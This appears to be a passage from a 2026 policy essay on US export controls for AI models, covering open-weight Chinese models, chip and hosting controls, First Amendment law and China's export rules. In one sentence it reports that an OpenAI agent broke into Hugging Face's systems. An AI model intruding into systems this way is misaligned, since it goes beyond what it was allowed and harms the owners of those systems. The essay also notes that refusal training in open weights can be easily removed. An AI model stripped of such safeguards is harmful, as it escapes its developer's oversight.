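A licence might also slow the rivals themselves, because they cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking partly because American companies block many answers on that subject, so K3 could not train on them. But GLM-5.2 does not fit this pattern, since CAISI (2026) found that its general ability matched that of an American model six months older, while its hacking ability matched that of one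 only four months older.

Five months is useful if defenders use the time to repair software. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the first months of its restricted release of Mythos Preview. The June letter would have wasted much of the delay it created, because it initially cut off the defenders too.

### What customers and governments did after June

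When customers in allied countries lost both models in June, their contracts gave them no remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with neighbours and keep open models in reserve. They doubt that many countries can train their own frontier models. The cost of training at least doubles each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power.

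Xi Jinping took advantage of the moment on 17 July, telling an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and warned against stretching the idea of national security. China had first proposed such an organisation in July 2025, so the proposal was not a response to the letter.

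The same is true of many national AI programmes. The European Union announced €20 billion for very large AI data centres in February 2025. South Korea chose five teams to build national models that August, and Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus a month later. Mistral, a French developer, had long promoted its independence from American suppliers as an advantage. The June letter strengthened the argument for such independence, but all of them already had plans and money.

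Developers of open models can make a similar offer without mentioning export controls. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or the developer later decides. AISI lists this among the benefits of open models.

Use of Chinese open models was also growing before June. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that their share of its traffic had risen from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Its customers are mostly developers who shop around, so the figures probably overstate the share among large companies, which often buy directly from one supplier. But CAISI found few downloads of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release in November 2025.

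*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two months to late August 2026 as a "breakout period" for open models. This was just after the shutdown, but K3 and GLM-5.3 also came out in that period and could do much of the programming work that customers had been paying Anthropic for. Earlier models in the same line were already much cheaper than Anthropic's. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both GLM-5.2 and a comparable Claude model could reliably complete, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and the Claude model about $15. Better and cheaper products would have won customers even if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

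Nobody has published figures that separate these causes. The most useful comparison would be between American and foreign customers of the same size. Both saw the new models and prices at the same time, but foreign customers had more reason to fear another letter. If foreign customers moved to open models noticeably faster than American ones after June, the letter was probably part of the reason.

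### The lead that American companies kept

The shutdown did no obvious lasting damage to Anthropic's sales. In August, Cloutier and colleagues put its revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Its next models also stayed ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index in November.

They also report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This sevenfold advantage should help American companies train larger models and serve more customers. It is the main reason to expect the gap to last, although Chinese developers have so far stayed within a few months of the frontier.

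Many buyers will pay for a model that is three months ahead. A bank repairing its software before hackers find the flaws wants the best model available, while a company that sorts customer complaints can use an older one. Anthropic's growing revenue is therefore consistent with open models taking over a large amount of routine work, and it does not show that foreign customers have stopped worrying about American controls.

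### Why published weights escape licensing

American export rules generally do not apply to published software and technology. BIS considers something published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company first held the weights back for two weeks while security partners tested the model.

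Changing the rules would not recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, as the developer of a closed model can. Developers can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily.

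The leading open developers are also Chinese. BIS put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, but the listing does not stop the company from building models or giving them away. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 afterwards.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls the absence of open models from the White House's framework a "blind spot". It also says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open tools help defenders everywhere. A critic replies that hospitals cannot change their methods in a week, as a gang of extortionists can.

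### What officials can still control

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models if officials apply them at the right points. Chips are the most important point of control, because a developer needs thousands of them for months to train a frontier model. Limits on chips may be one reason Chinese models are still behind.

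Chip controls are a much weaker way to stop someone from running a finished model. Woodward and Rogoyski give K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, these take up 2,800 gigabytes, which could fit on 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each parameter less precisely can roughly halve the number of chips. Serving millions of customers would take far more, but a small group of hackers would not need to do that. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

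Officials could also restrict hosting. Few companies want to maintain their own servers, so most would use an open model through a cloud provider. Several of the largest providers are American, and the government could order them to stop offering a particular Chinese model and tell Hugging Face to remove the weights. Ordinary customers would probably notice, but determined users could download the model from ModelScope, a similar site owned by Alibaba.

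American companies publish weights too. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, less than six months after it warned officials about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Raschka's measure, Ergo matched the general score of Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 175 days earlier. The comparison does not cover hacking, and Ergo may be much less dangerous than Fable 5. If officials want to stop an American company from releasing a dangerous open model, they have to act before it publishes the weights.

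A ban on releasing open-weight models would also have drawbacks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models, partly so that foreign users would not build everything on Chinese ones. If only American companies had to stop publishing open models, those users would have to choose between open Chinese models and closed American ones that Washington can switch off.

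### Weights and the First Amendment

An American company could argue that a licence requirement for publishing weights restricts its speech. In *Bernstein* and *Junger*, the courts treated encryption source code as a way for people to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers publish them so that others can study and change a model, which is a way of sharing knowledge.

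Recent Supreme Court decisions help both sides. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court treated a social media company's choice of posts as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the answer might differ if the company left the choice to an AI system. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They asked whether it served an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. They gave great weight to the government's judgment about national security.

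A narrow rule could pass that test if it covered only the weights of models that had shown a serious ability to break into computers. BIS has a precedent in a 2020 rule, which applies export controls to files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, even if somebody posts them on a public website. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend an earlier control on such files, though it did not decide whether the control violated the First Amendment.

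The government would still have to show that the rule reduced the danger, which is difficult if a comparable Chinese model is already online. A similar problem arose in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper published much the same information.

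A private is-informed letter would be harder to defend than a published rule. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a permit system that does not depend on what people say must give officials adequate standards and allow effective review in court. It would be hard to show that an is-informed letter meets either requirement. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a rule with a technical threshold, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a judge.

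Officials would face a different objection if they tried to stop Americans from downloading Chinese models. Americans have a First Amendment right to receive information from abroad, even when the sender, such as Moonshot in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights itself. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 1965, when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist publications sent from other countries.

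### China's power to restrict its own models

Foreign users of Chinese open models depend on Beijing continuing to let companies publish them. China passed an Export Control Law in 2020 and maintains a list of technologies that cannot be exported without permission. In August 2020 it added the kind of recommendation technology that TikTok uses, which gave the government a say in any sale of the app. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with these rules.

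Beijing could use the same powers on model weights, or simply tell a few companies to stop releasing them. Chinese companies already need regulators' approval before offering AI services to the public in China, so they have a strong reason to comply. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in November shows that China was not enforcing a general ban then. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's changes to its model were presented as the companies' own decisions.

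China has reasons to keep weights open, since open weights help its companies win foreign users and support Xi's claim to be sharing AI with poorer countries while the United States withholds it. But a model that can attack Firefox could also be used against Chinese banks and ministries, and the reasons for restriction will get stronger as the models improve.

If Beijing did stop further releases, people would keep the copies they already had. New open models would have to come from elsewhere, and on 3 December the best American one was 84 days further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro. Beijing's decision would then lengthen the delay that American licensing could impose. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore describe open models as a more capable substitute than people often assume, but also a more politically exposed one.

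### How the technology differs from encryption

The table compares encryption software with frontier models on the points that matter most for enforcement.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off existing users | Exported copies kept working | A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but not a downloaded one |
| Building a rival | One good programmer could do it | A developer needs a large data centre and scarce chips |
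| Copying the finished product | A floppy disk was enough | Kimi K3 takes about six hours over a one-gigabit connection |
| Running it | Any personal computer | About 35 H100 chips for Kimi K3 |
| Becoming outdated | A strong cipher can last for decades | Better models appear within months |

American officials have advantages this time, because few companies can train a frontier model and the government can have a hosted one switched off. These advantages shrink once somebody publishes an equivalent model. Training methods also spread through research papers, employees who change jobs and the answers closed models give customers. Chip licensing can make later models slower and more expensive to build, but it doesn't restrict models that are already online.

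The two controls also had different targets. The NSA mostly wanted to read ordinary foreign traffic, so it could tolerate a few determined people using PGP. With models that can hack, a few determined people are the main danger. Keeping Mythos 5 from millions of foreign office workers achieves very little if one criminal group can run K3.1 Pro on a few dozen rented chips.
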